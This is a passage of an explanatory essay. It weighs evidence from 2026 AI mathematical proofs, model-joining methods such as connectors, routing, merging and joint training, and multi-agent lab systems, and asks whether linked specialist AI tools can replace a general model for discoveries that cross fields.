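| Victor Wang | The power of sequences of growing degree, which had precedents elsewhere |
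| Melanie Matchett Wood | Applying one field to another, on a problem that had given the right experts no reason to assemble |

Several of these explanations include breadth of knowledge, but always alongside other factors. Bloom thinks that a human discoverer would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to finish. Only the last of these requires knowledge of a second field. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to look for a disproof.

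Shankar's reflection draws on the model's recorded reasoning, so it is better evidence than general impressions of AI. The model spent most of that reasoning looking for a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it found the crucial one. This suggests that both breadth and readiness to doubt the conjecture helped, although Gowers points out that a model may do further thinking that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

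Gowers also proposes measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits, an expert without them could try all 2^k possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof. For example, ten yes-or-no hints would replace a search through 1,024 sequences. For the unit distance problem, he suggests hints such as looking for a counterexample and generalising Erdős's grid, and Sawin added the hint of trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short. However, a surprising hint should count for more than its length. Looking for a counterexample, for instance, was surprising to people who believed the conjecture.

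Wood goes further and believes that if people with the nine mathematicians' range of expertise had looked for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. If she is right, a group of specialists could have replaced the general model, provided that someone assembled them and told them to look for a counterexample. But she made this judgement after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call finished proofs obvious. Wood also accepts that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. The model's advantage may have been that OpenAI could apply all of that expertise to a long list of problems without first knowing which ones needed it.

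### Proofs from within one field

Some of the most important AI proofs later in 2026 relied on more closely related ideas. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Under this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Claude did not prove it then, but Anthropic reports that it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, drawing on decades of research into the same question. The search was extensive but mostly followed approaches that specialists had already developed. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subordinate agents.

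In October OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof used no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that one would need them. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Some of the techniques came from Dunn and another number theorist, Maksym Radziwiłł. The proof recombined ideas that people in the field already had, which fits the citation evidence that many breakthroughs don't need distant sources.

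The proof of the full hypothesis followed in November, and a person had a much larger part in it. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist, worked with Claude for weeks to adapt an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles an analogous problem in a different number system. Stepanov's argument depends on counting repeated zeros, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge guided the work to a promising setting, and Claude proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of operations from the theory of automorphic forms, a branch of number theory that Alpöge knew much less well. The resulting formal proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that two independently written checkers accepted the proof.

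The knowledge in this case was split between a specialist and a general model. Alpöge supplied the guiding analogy without having mastered everything the proof used, which counts against the idea that one mind must hold both bodies of knowledge being combined. But the model had wide knowledge of number theory, so the case doesn't show that a narrower tool would have been enough. It is also unclear how much Alpöge and the model each contributed. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist, attributes Alpöge's record of AI-assisted theorems partly to skill in using the models and partly to better models and more computing power, but could not say how much to each, in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*.

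Also in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous P versus NP question. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, and the question was whether permanents could also be calculated quickly using additions and multiplications. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explain that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent of an n-by-n table requires at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a positive constant. A polynomial such as n^k equals 2^(k log n) if the logarithm is to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

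The VP versus VNP problem connects different fields, but people had made that connection long before the AI proofs. Leslie Valiant recast a question about counting as one about polynomials in the 1970s, and a later programme brought in algebraic geometry and representation theory. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps. 张 quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge as saying that the work went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. Gur's judgement concerns technical power, which a model could have without drawing on distant fields.

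### Counting the failures

Famous proofs are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds, just as the stories of Darwin and Shannon are weak evidence of how often borrowing works. Wood points out that the unit distance paper omits all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented selected solutions to problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying the company had tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not say how many.

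Some groups do publish results for a whole set of problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to search for better solutions, on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant area could have obtained any one of the improvements. On that view, the system's strength was covering many areas quickly.

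Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026, *ProofCouncil*) collected 30 open problems from researchers and gave them to a group of general models in which one writes a proof and another criticises it. Those researchers had reviewed 21 of the attempts and judged five to be complete solutions, two more to be promising, eight to be useful partial progress and four to be little progress. In the remaining two, the system had misread the problem and solved an easier one. Misreading is a particular danger in work that crosses fields, because a correct result can answer a question that nobody in the target field was asking.

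These success rates all combine problems that needed ideas from another field with problems that didn't. A general model could have the same overall rate whether it solved a quarter of each kind or did well on one and almost never solved the other.

### Links that need an experiment

Laboratory hypotheses can't be tested as quickly or decisively as mathematical results. In 2025, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on a general-purpose model, how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis was that they pick up tails from different viruses, which the team had already confirmed by experiment but not yet published. The system took days to reach a result that had taken the team years. But the team had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, so the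 remaining step was short, and it lay entirely within microbiology.

In the same year, Robin, a group of AI agents built by the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed that the glaucoma drug ripasudil might treat dry macular degeneration. Researchers tested the drug on retinal cells and found that it helped the cells clear away debris. This supports the proposed mechanism, but a benefit in cells may not carry over to patients. Both diseases affect the eye, so an eye specialist could plausibly have made the link.

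### The missing comparison

OpenAI's disproof shows that a general-purpose model can connect distant fields, but it doesn't show that the alternatives can't. None of these results comes from a trial that compared them on the same problem with the same effort.

Eighty years of human failure to settle the conjecture are weak evidence of what specialists could do if they had a way to find each other, whether through an open contest, literature-linking software or a system built from specialist models. People worked on the problem without good links between specialists, and few of them knew the relevant number theory. Bloom thinks that most of the effort went into proving the conjecture, which is false. The one contributor who reports trying to disprove it with number fields did so only briefly.

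It is also unclear how general the model needed to be. OpenAI's model was trained on far more than mathematics, but its disproof used only mathematics, so a system trained on mathematics alone could in principle have had all the knowledge it needed. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for the value of breadth across branches of mathematics than for the value of a single model that also covers biology and engineering.

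The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the FirstProof challenge, a set of ten unpublished problems. Schmitt and colleagues compare their group of models with a single query to GPT-5.5-Pro, one of the models in the group. On the nine problems where both can be compared, the group solved six at about $350 each and the single query solved four at about $12 each. A difference of two problems could easily be chance. More importantly, every model in the group was a general one, so the comparison tests the value of criticism and extra computing, not whether narrow systems can match a broad one.

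Epoch AI has assembled 68 Erdős problems, all unsolved in August 2026, that would suit a better trial. Models attempt them with a library of papers and no internet access. Researchers could give one general model the whole library, and give the same budget to several specialist systems and a program or person that passes suggestions between them. They would count every failure and ask mathematicians afterwards which solutions had needed ideas from another field. Building the specialists would be the hard part, because a general model told to act as a geometer would still know number theory.

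## Joining specialist AI models through shared representations or interfaces

Whether linked specialist models can match a general one depends on the links as well as the specialists. Ho's case for a single scientific model rests on its shared representation. During training, a model learns to turn each input into a long list of numbers, and a model trained on several fields uses the same kind of list for all of them. If it learns from data on fluids how a disturbance spreads, it can also use the numbers that encode this pattern when it works on plasma. Separate models each have their own lists and exchange only what their interface carries, which might be a sentence, a table or a single score.

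### What an interface leaves out

Suppose a chemistry model describes each compound with two internal numbers, one for charge and one for flexibility, but its interface outputs only their average. Compound P has 0.9 for charge and 0.1 for flexibility, and compound Q has the reverse, so both score 0.5. A biology model used to find flexible compounds can't distinguish P from Q by that score. A model trained on both fields could use the flexibility number directly.

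Developers could add flexibility to the report, but only if they knew that it mattered. An interface therefore does the least harm when people already understand how two fields are connected, and the most when nobody has thought of the connection. Joint training can also lose important information, because a model with limited capacity may discard what its training tasks don't reward.

Text carries far more information than a single score, but it still loses some. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a coding model tells a writing model where to insert some content. The instruction doesn't make clear that a certain symbol separates paragraphs, so the writing model puts the content in the wrong place.

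Fu and colleagues also measured how much information a model's internal record of a question holds beyond the question's words. A language model stores a record of each word as it reads, and that record depends on what it read earlier. One model answered 58.4% of questions correctly when it read only the question, and 63.4% when it read some worked examples first. When the researchers deleted the record of the examples and kept only the record of the question, the model still scored 62.3%. About four-fifths of the benefit therefore came from how the model had encoded the question, and another model that received only the question's text would not have gained it.

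### Messages, tool calls and connectors

The loosest way to join models is to have them send messages or call each other as tools. This works with almost any pair of systems because a program only has to pass text or data between them. Fu and colleagues compared text messages with direct transfer, in which a small trained network converts one model's internal record into a form the other can use. Direct transfer was 6.4% to 14.2% more accurate than single models, but only about 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate than text messages, which suggests that text messages already gave part of the benefit. In one pairing, the text exchange took 1.6 seconds per question and direct transfer took 0.45 seconds. These were fairly small language models answering multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not apply to specialist systems doing research.

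*Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a simpler method that blends two models' internal records without a trained converter. But the records must have the same dimensions, and the tests used only models from one family that divide text into the same units. A language model and a protein-structure program are unlikely to meet that condition.

An earlier system, CALM, showed that a trained connector can join models that differ more. In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) kept two language models unchanged and trained new layers between them. These layers convert the first model's internal vectors to the length the second model uses, select the information relevant to the second model's current step, and add the result to the second model's own vectors.

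In a test of the connector, a small model memorised a list of numbers assigned to 25,000 short strings of letters. A larger model could do arithmetic but had never seen the list. If three strings stand for 10, 22 and 24, the first plus the second minus the third is 8. The small model solved 0.7% of such problems and the larger one solved none. When the connector joined them, the two models solved 84.3%, although the connector had trained on only 20% of the strings.

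That comparison overstates the connector's advantage, because neither model alone had what the task required. A stronger baseline would be for the small model to pass the numbers to the larger one as text. The small model could replace strings with the right numbers 98.1% of the time, and the larger one solved 73.7% of ordinary sums. If their errors were independent, this baseline would have solved about 72% of the problems. On this estimate, the connector gained about 12 percentage points over passing text, and some of that may have come from the extra practice its training provided.

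Bansal and colleagues also compared the connector with further training of the larger model on the specialist's data, which is closer to joint training. Neither method was better on every task. In translation from ten rare languages, the larger model scored 41.7 alone, 46.1 with the connector and 48.2 after further training. On mathematics problems in such languages, the corresponding scores were 22.5, 25.0 and 22.6. Further training also improved the model's ability to write code from a description much more than the connector did, but it made the model worse at explaining Python code. The connector largely avoided such damage because it left the original model unchanged.

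A connector is more basically limited as a tool for discovery because its developers have already decided that two kinds of knowledge belong together when they choose which models to join and supply examples that need both. They don't need to know what link the joined system will find, but they have narrowed the search considerably.

### Routing, merging and joint training

Routing sends each piece of work to the specialist best suited to it. The simplest kind picks one model for a whole question. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) routes each fragment of text separately, and is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts with the same public model and trains a copy of some of its layers, called an expert, on private data. The original layers stay frozen and run alongside the copy during training, so every expert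 learns to work with the same original layers. Each expert also gets a list of numbers that summarises its subject. A router compares each fragment with these lists and activates the experts that match best, which can differ at each layer of the model.

Merging goes further and combines the specialists into one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual method is to average the specialists' weights. This can fail even when two models always give the same output. Suppose each model multiplies its input by two weights in turn. One has weights 2 and 3 and the other has −2 and −3, so both multiply the input by 6. The averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the merged model always outputs zero. Models that start from the same weights are less likely to differ in this way, but training on different subjects can still make their weights diverge.

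Shi and colleagues compared these methods using public web text and specialist data on mathematics, code and education. The scores are averages over 24 tasks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| One specialist chosen for each question | 40.0 to 40.8 |
| Averaged weights | 39.6 |
| Averaged weights, adjusted for each question | 42.2 |
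| Averaged outputs | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, equal compute but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, equal data but twice the compute | 51.5 |

Crude ways of joining the specialists did worse than the mathematics specialist on its own. When a model chose one specialist per question, the results depended heavily on which model made the choice, with a mathematics score of 41.5 for one chooser and 21.5 for another. FlexOlmo did much better and scored between the two jointly trained models. Neither of those models matched FlexOlmo in both data and compute, so the comparison doesn't show whether joint training is better when both are equal.

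Coordinating the experts during training helped. Without the final tuning of the router, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the experts trained without their frozen partner. The combined model also lost some specialist skill, scoring 17.3 on code, compared with 22.4 for the code specialist and 27.0 for joint training with twice the compute.

FlexOlmo scored 59.9 on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 57.0 for the public model and 57.7 for the best specialist. The specialists may have combined their knowledge on individual questions, or different specialists may have helped with different questions. Only tasks that require knowledge of two fields at once could distinguish these explanations.

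FlexOlmo's specialists were also broadly trained. Each began as a public model trained on a trillion tokens (fragments of text) from the general web and was then trained on 50 billion tokens from its own subject, so about 95% of its training was general. The result shows that separate groups can extend a broad model without pooling their data, but it doesn't show that they could do without the broad model.

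### Joint training on molecules and materials

Training on several fields at once can make a model worse at each of them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Meta's UMA models in chemistry and materials science. They predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, as a faster substitute for quantum calculations. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (*UMA*, 2025) trained them on nearly 500 million structures from five datasets, covering molecules, solid materials, catalysts, molecular crystals and porous materials that capture carbon dioxide.

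The effect of joint training depended on the size and design of the model. Small models that used all their weights for every structure always did worse when trained on all the datasets than on just one. To fix this, Wood and colleagues gave the small model 32 sets of weights, which it blends according to the elements present, the electric charge and the kind of calculation. For one molecule it might use 70% of one set and 30% of another. The model makes the blend once, before a simulation starts, so the extra weights barely slow the simulation down. With this design, the small joint model roughly matched small models trained on a single dataset.

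Joint training helped most in the largest model, even without the blending. Large models trained on one dataset often began to memorise it, but the joint model didn't, and its errors were lower in most cases. The exception was errors on the forces within molecules, which were already small. A large model seems to have enough capacity to learn what the fields share, while in a small model, fitting one field leaves less capacity for the others.

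Comparisons with published specialist models are also mixed. The small UMA model had an error of 2.13 kilojoules per mole for the energy that holds molecular crystals together, compared with 6.18 for a specialist. But on one test of solid materials, the best specialist had an energy error of 14.9 units, compared with 18.2 for the medium UMA model, and a specialist in porous materials predicted forces more accurately. UMA's most striking result, an error about 80% lower for molecules sticking to catalysts, may have little to do with joint training. Wood and colleagues point out that UMA calculates total energies and subtracts them, which may work better than predicting the difference directly, as most earlier models did.

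All five datasets concern atoms that obey the same physics, so UMA tests joint training across closely related fields, much like the fluid models in Ho's essay. The tests measure accuracy on known kinds of prediction, and none requires the model to identify an idea from one field that would solve a problem in another.

### Whether separate models converge

Specialist models would be easier to join if they had already learned similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If they are right, a connector between two capable models would have little to translate and might need only a few training examples.

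Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from comparing which items vision and language models represent as similar. For a photograph and its caption, a vision model finds the ten most similar photographs in a collection, and a language model finds the ten most similar captions. If three of those captions belong to three of those photographs, the agreement is 0.3. The researchers found that agreement with vision models was higher for more capable language models.

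Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the collection of only 1,024 pairs was too small to show this. If a collection contains few cars, both models will pick the same ones because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks one of the same make. Average agreement was 0.135 in the small collection and 0.008 in one of 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, and agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise in agreement levels off in recent language models.

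Researchers still disagree about whether similarity scores show that models' representations are converging. Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that larger models can get higher scores by chance, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). Correcting for this removed most of the trend towards greater overall similarity, but models still increasingly agreed about close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the overall trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming".

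Two models can score high for similarity without sharing knowledge. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the resemblance therefore came from the models' common design. The trained models resembled each other mainly in how they encoded a question and much less in how they reasoned towards an answer.

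Scientific models show both real convergence and similarity that comes from missing information. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations closer to that of the best model, a version of UMA. Models given molecules as strings of letters also had representations similar to those of models given the positions of atoms. But when the materials models were given large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that left out important chemical information. Similarity between two specialist models therefore doesn't guarantee that either represents an unfamiliar structure well, and such structures are common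 in work that crosses fields.

Even if the models' representations really converged, researchers would still need a way to join the models. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) points out that similarity scores don't provide one, and that alignment is hardest where small differences in meaning matter. Matching broad categories might help a program choose which field to consult, but passing on a precise result, such as why one compound binds and a near-identical one doesn't, requires the finer detail on which the models differ. CALM and Cache-to-Cache suggest that a trained connector can carry some of this detail without full convergence, but their developers had to supply the training examples.

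### Which component makes the link

Two well-known systems already combine AI models to do laboratory science. In the Virtual Lab, built by James Zou's group at Stanford with John Pak of the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a human sets a problem and a lead agent assembles a team to work on it. One team's task was to find a better basis for a vaccine against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Stanford's *Researchers create 'virtual scientists' to solve complex biological problems* (2025) reports that the lead agent created agents for immunology, computational biology and machine learning, and that a critic looked for mistakes. The team chose to work with nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, partly because smaller molecules are easier to model. The agents also asked for software, which the researchers provided.

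The agents in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) devised a procedure that made small changes to four known nanobodies. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, estimated whether each change was plausible. A version of AlphaFold predicted how the altered nanobody would fit the virus, and the program Rosetta estimated how tightly it would bind. A weighted score combined the three results. Of the 92 nanobodies that the team selected, more than 90% could be produced in bacteria, and two gained the ability to bind to new variants, though nobody has yet shown that these two would protect a patient.

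Specialist tools did most of the calculation, and they exchanged little more than sequences, structures and scores. But language-model agents chose the nanobodies, selected the tools and decided how to combine their outputs, so the linking step came from a general model. Pak, quoted in Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly*, called the resulting procedure "quite creative". Kim and colleagues add that agents with specialist roles did better than generic ones, which repeated themselves and often failed to agree. But even the agents with specialist roles had a language model's broad knowledge.

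Google's AI co-scientist, which proposed the hypothesis about virus tails and bacterial DNA, has a similar structure. Its agents, based on the language model Gemini, generate hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). The agents can search the web and consult specialist models for feedback. Human experts set the goal and choose which hypotheses to test.

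Its most relevant result links cancer with liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Here too, the general model proposed the connection. The system proposed three targets among the proteins that control gene activity, along with drugs that act on them. Drugs for two of the targets reduced fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, was already approved in the US to treat cancer.

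The system's leukaemia results show that such proposals still need a lot of sorting. Experts picked three drugs that the system had suggested without earlier laboratory evidence, and one, KIRA6, worked well against one line of leukaemia cells. The non-leukaemia cells used for comparison needed 18 times as much of the drug for the same effect. But two other leukaemia lines needed even more, so KIRA6 would harm the comparison cells before it stopped either line.

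It is also unclear how much the co-scientist's elaborate structure improves on a single general model. Experts ranked its answers to 11 research problems against those of three such models. It had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

Neither system tests whether narrow tools are enough alone. In the Virtual Lab, the general model could still propose nanobodies without the specialist tools, but it would have difficulty picking good ones. If the general model were removed, a person would have to connect the three specialist programs.

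### A fair experiment

A direct test would compare one model trained on two fields with two linked specialists, using problems that need both fields. FlexOlmo comes closest, but its specialists are built from the same general model, and most of its tasks cover a single subject. In a fair test, the specialists would have to be trained from scratch. They would still need ordinary language to exchange messages, so every model should also train on the same basic text, with material from both fields removed.

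Matching the resources of a joint model and a pair of specialists is difficult. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights a model uses times the amount of data. Suppose each specialist has 1 billion weights and trains on 100 billion tokens. Counting in billions, the pair uses 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 units of compute. A joint model with 2 billion weights that trains on all 200 billion tokens uses 400. Halving its size reduces this to 200, but it then has half as many weights as the pair, and the UMA results show that small joint models can perform worse for that reason. A joint model with 2 billion weights that activates only half of them for each token would match the pair on data, compute and size. The researchers should also limit the compute each system spends on answering, since two models could otherwise exchange messages for hours.

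The specialist models should be tested with several kinds of connection: a simple program that passes text between them, a trained connector, and a general model that relays between them. If they matched the joint model only when connected through the general model, their success would have depended on that model's breadth. The connector's training examples must not reveal the links in the test.

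The problems could come from discoveries that joined the two fields after the training data's cutoff date. The researchers would remove earlier documents that discuss the fields together, so that the joint model couldn't recall a link it had read. They would also include problems from within each field, to check that each specialist was as competent as the joint model in its own field.

As in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, each system should attempt every problem first without help and then with a hint. Here, the hint would name the relevant idea from the other field. The table gives invented results.

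| System | Solved without a hint | Solved with a hint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 40% | 60% | Baseline for comparison |
| Linked specialists, outcome A | 38% | 59% | The interface is good enough |
| Linked specialists, outcome B | 15% | 58% | They miss links but can use them |
| Linked specialists, outcome C | 15% | 20% | They can't use a link even when told of it |

Outcome B would favour better search tools, while outcome C would be much stronger support for a shared representation.

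The test would need about 350 problems for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 30%, if the systems faced separate sets. It might need fewer if they all faced the same problems. Real discoveries that join two chosen fields may be too rare to supply this many, so most of the problems might have to be artificial, like the arithmetic with memorised strings but set in real subject matter. The researchers should also repeat the test with both closely related and distant pairs of fields, because molecules and materials share their physics, and a joint model might gain from training on both without being any better at connecting, say, immunology with the study of computer networks.

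## Whether linked specialist tools can replace a general system

Nobody has tested whether linked specialist tools can replace a general system, so both sides of the debate rely on indirect evidence. The engineer Eric Drexler made the most detailed case for linked specialists in his 2019 proposal for comprehensive AI services.

### Drexler's services

Drexler uses "service" to mean an AI system that performs a bounded task. A collection of services could become as capable as a general agent because one of them would develop new services. If chemists needed a tool that didn't exist yet, the development service would build it. Drexler intends "comprehensive" to be as broad as "general", so he is proposing a different way to organise the same abilities.

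He expects science to benefit because researchers already divide their work. Developing one medical test or treatment takes many kinds of expertise, and a different AI system could automate each part while people kept control of funding, experiments on living subjects and treatment. He also argues that specialised fields depend little on each other, so people or machines can learn organic chemistry and financial management separately.

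The case for linked specialist tools is convincing for everyday work. But the argument for general AI is about rare links between fields, and those links could be important even if the fields usually have little to do with each other.

Services can also draw on knowledge from other fields. Drexler points out that a translation system would work better with knowledge of chemistry, history and engineering, though its task would still be translation. His services could therefore be much broader than a domain tool such as AlphaFold.

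Drexler suggests matching tasks with services by representing both as lists of numbers and choosing the service closest to the task. Suppose the first number measures how much something concerns drug effects and the second how much it concerns molecular structure. A toxicology question might be (1, 0.2), a toxicology service (1, 0) and a crystallography service (0.1, 1). By cosine similarity, the question scores 0.98 with the toxicology service and 0.29 with the crystallography service, so it goes to toxicology. In the InnoCentive contest, however, a crystallographer solved the problem after toxicologists had failed. Drexler would train the numbers so that closeness predicts how well a service performs. That could help after crystallography services had solved a few toxicology problems, but probably not with the first one.

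### Aguirre's tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, a combination he wants to prohibit in AI. This suggests that tools without all three would be less effective. He expects the loss to be small because narrow systems already outperform people at some kinds of scientific prediction, and scientists can supply what the tools lack.

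In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), Aguirre recommended starting with a problem and building only the kind of system it needs. He said a language model would struggle to do what AlphaFold does, but also that some abilities may come only with generality, since it would be hard to build a system that can write poetry but not essays. Noticing links between distant fields could be another such ability. Aguirre's plan for science already includes a broad system that could do the linking, because its narrow systems are "guided by" general ones that are neither superintelligent nor very autonomous.

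Aguirre also argues in *Keep The Future Human* that if tools are not enough, people can wait until general AI is safe, and almost everyone will still receive its benefits. People who die of a curable disease during the wait will miss those benefits. Whether waiting is justified despite these deaths depends on how long it lasts and how likely a rushed system is to cause a catastrophe.

### Are people general?

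Two papers from 2026 question whether human intelligence is a good argument for building general AI. In one of them, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history but plays far worse than ordinary computers. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. For science and medicine, they recommend building the strongest specialist systems and engineering the coordination between them.

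The theorem gives little support to Goldfeder and colleagues' recommendation, because it covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas scientific fields share mathematics and physics. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, as it did for Meta's largest chemistry and materials model. Their main example is that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, but protein folding has much less in common with folding laundry than with drug design.

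According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk say that brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder's team answers that real people have little of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That fraction could still include all of science. The team wants a system that can learn to surpass people at any human task, so it is arguing for specialised parts, not for limited abilities overall.

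Kilov was responding to researchers who define intelligence as doing "more with less", such as using one inverse square law for both gravity and electric charge. He argued that expertise is usually less flexible. His evidence includes a study in which expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law, and another in which strong chess players reused a familiar solution and missed a better one that weaker players found. These results show that narrow competence can be very useful, but they also suggest that specialists may keep using familiar methods when they need an idea from elsewhere.

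He adds that scientists with several breakthroughs may just be lucky. He says that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get at least 15 heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point. He also cites evidence that a scientist's biggest success is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers. If success depends mainly on the number of attempts, many specialist systems could match a brilliant generalist. But that evidence is about when in a career success comes, and doesn't show that distant and familiar combinations succeed equally often.

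### The case for an integrated system

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the services proposal with Drexler, makes a broader case for integration than Ho's argument from shared representations. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he says that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

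Ngo doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. To write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He doesn't object to modules themselves, only to requiring that people specify or understand what each one does, because systems that learn their own internal structure often perform better. He also thinks that if many services need the same abilities, it will be more efficient to combine those services.

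Drexler argues that a general agent needs some mechanism to coordinate its abilities, that building it into a single opaque system only hides it, and that separate services could use an equivalent one. That may be true, but people have to plan the links between separate models, whereas training can produce this mechanism within a single model without anyone understanding it.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* still agrees with much of the proposal but says it neglected foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It reads Drexler as having expected a new model, trained from scratch, for each task. Many of today's specialist tools instead begin as general models. Drexler has since written in *AI Prospects* that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. This view keeps the division of labour but gives one of the roles to a generalist.

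*How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's* describes a similar arrangement, in which a manager AI gives tasks to expert AIs, and predicts that such systems will dominate in the near term. Ngo also expected services to replace people in most difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system exists, but he thinks unified agents will eventually overtake these services. In a later exchange, he noted that AI systems that were far from general had solved several of the field's "grand challenges". People can therefore overestimate how much generality a hard problem needs.

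### Who makes the link

People who link specialist tools may be slow or miss some links. Using a capable general model instead would make the system as a whole no longer narrow.

Kilov describes a 1998 chess tournament that shows how well people and tools can work together. Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, when both men used computers to handle tactics. The computers removed much of Kasparov's advantage and let the players concentrate on strategy. Scientists might direct specialist tools in the same way. But chess programs later surpassed people at the whole game, so the human contribution may not stay useful.

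People could also struggle to keep up with the tools' suggestions. If tools suggest 1,000 links a day and a scientist takes ten minutes to judge each, she needs 21 eight-hour days to get through one day's suggestions. How much the delay matters depends on the field. The fish oil trial took 17 weeks, so an extra day choosing what to test would have added less than 1%. In mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, human review could take up a much larger share of the total time.

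When a scientist links specialist tools herself, missed connections are a greater problem than delay, because she can't follow up a connection she never sees. A general model can search more widely, and language-model agents did much of the linking in both the Virtual Lab and Google's co-scientist. Several options between a person and a general agent could also link the tools.

| Who or what makes the link | Breadth | What it can do | Main weakness |
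|---|---|---|---|
| Person with domain tools | One person's knowledge | Direct the research | Slow, and misses unfamiliar fields |
| Search program | Wide coverage, little understanding | List possible sources | Someone else must recognise and adapt the idea |
| Model of a few neighbouring fields | Limited | Propose and explain links | Misses more distant links |
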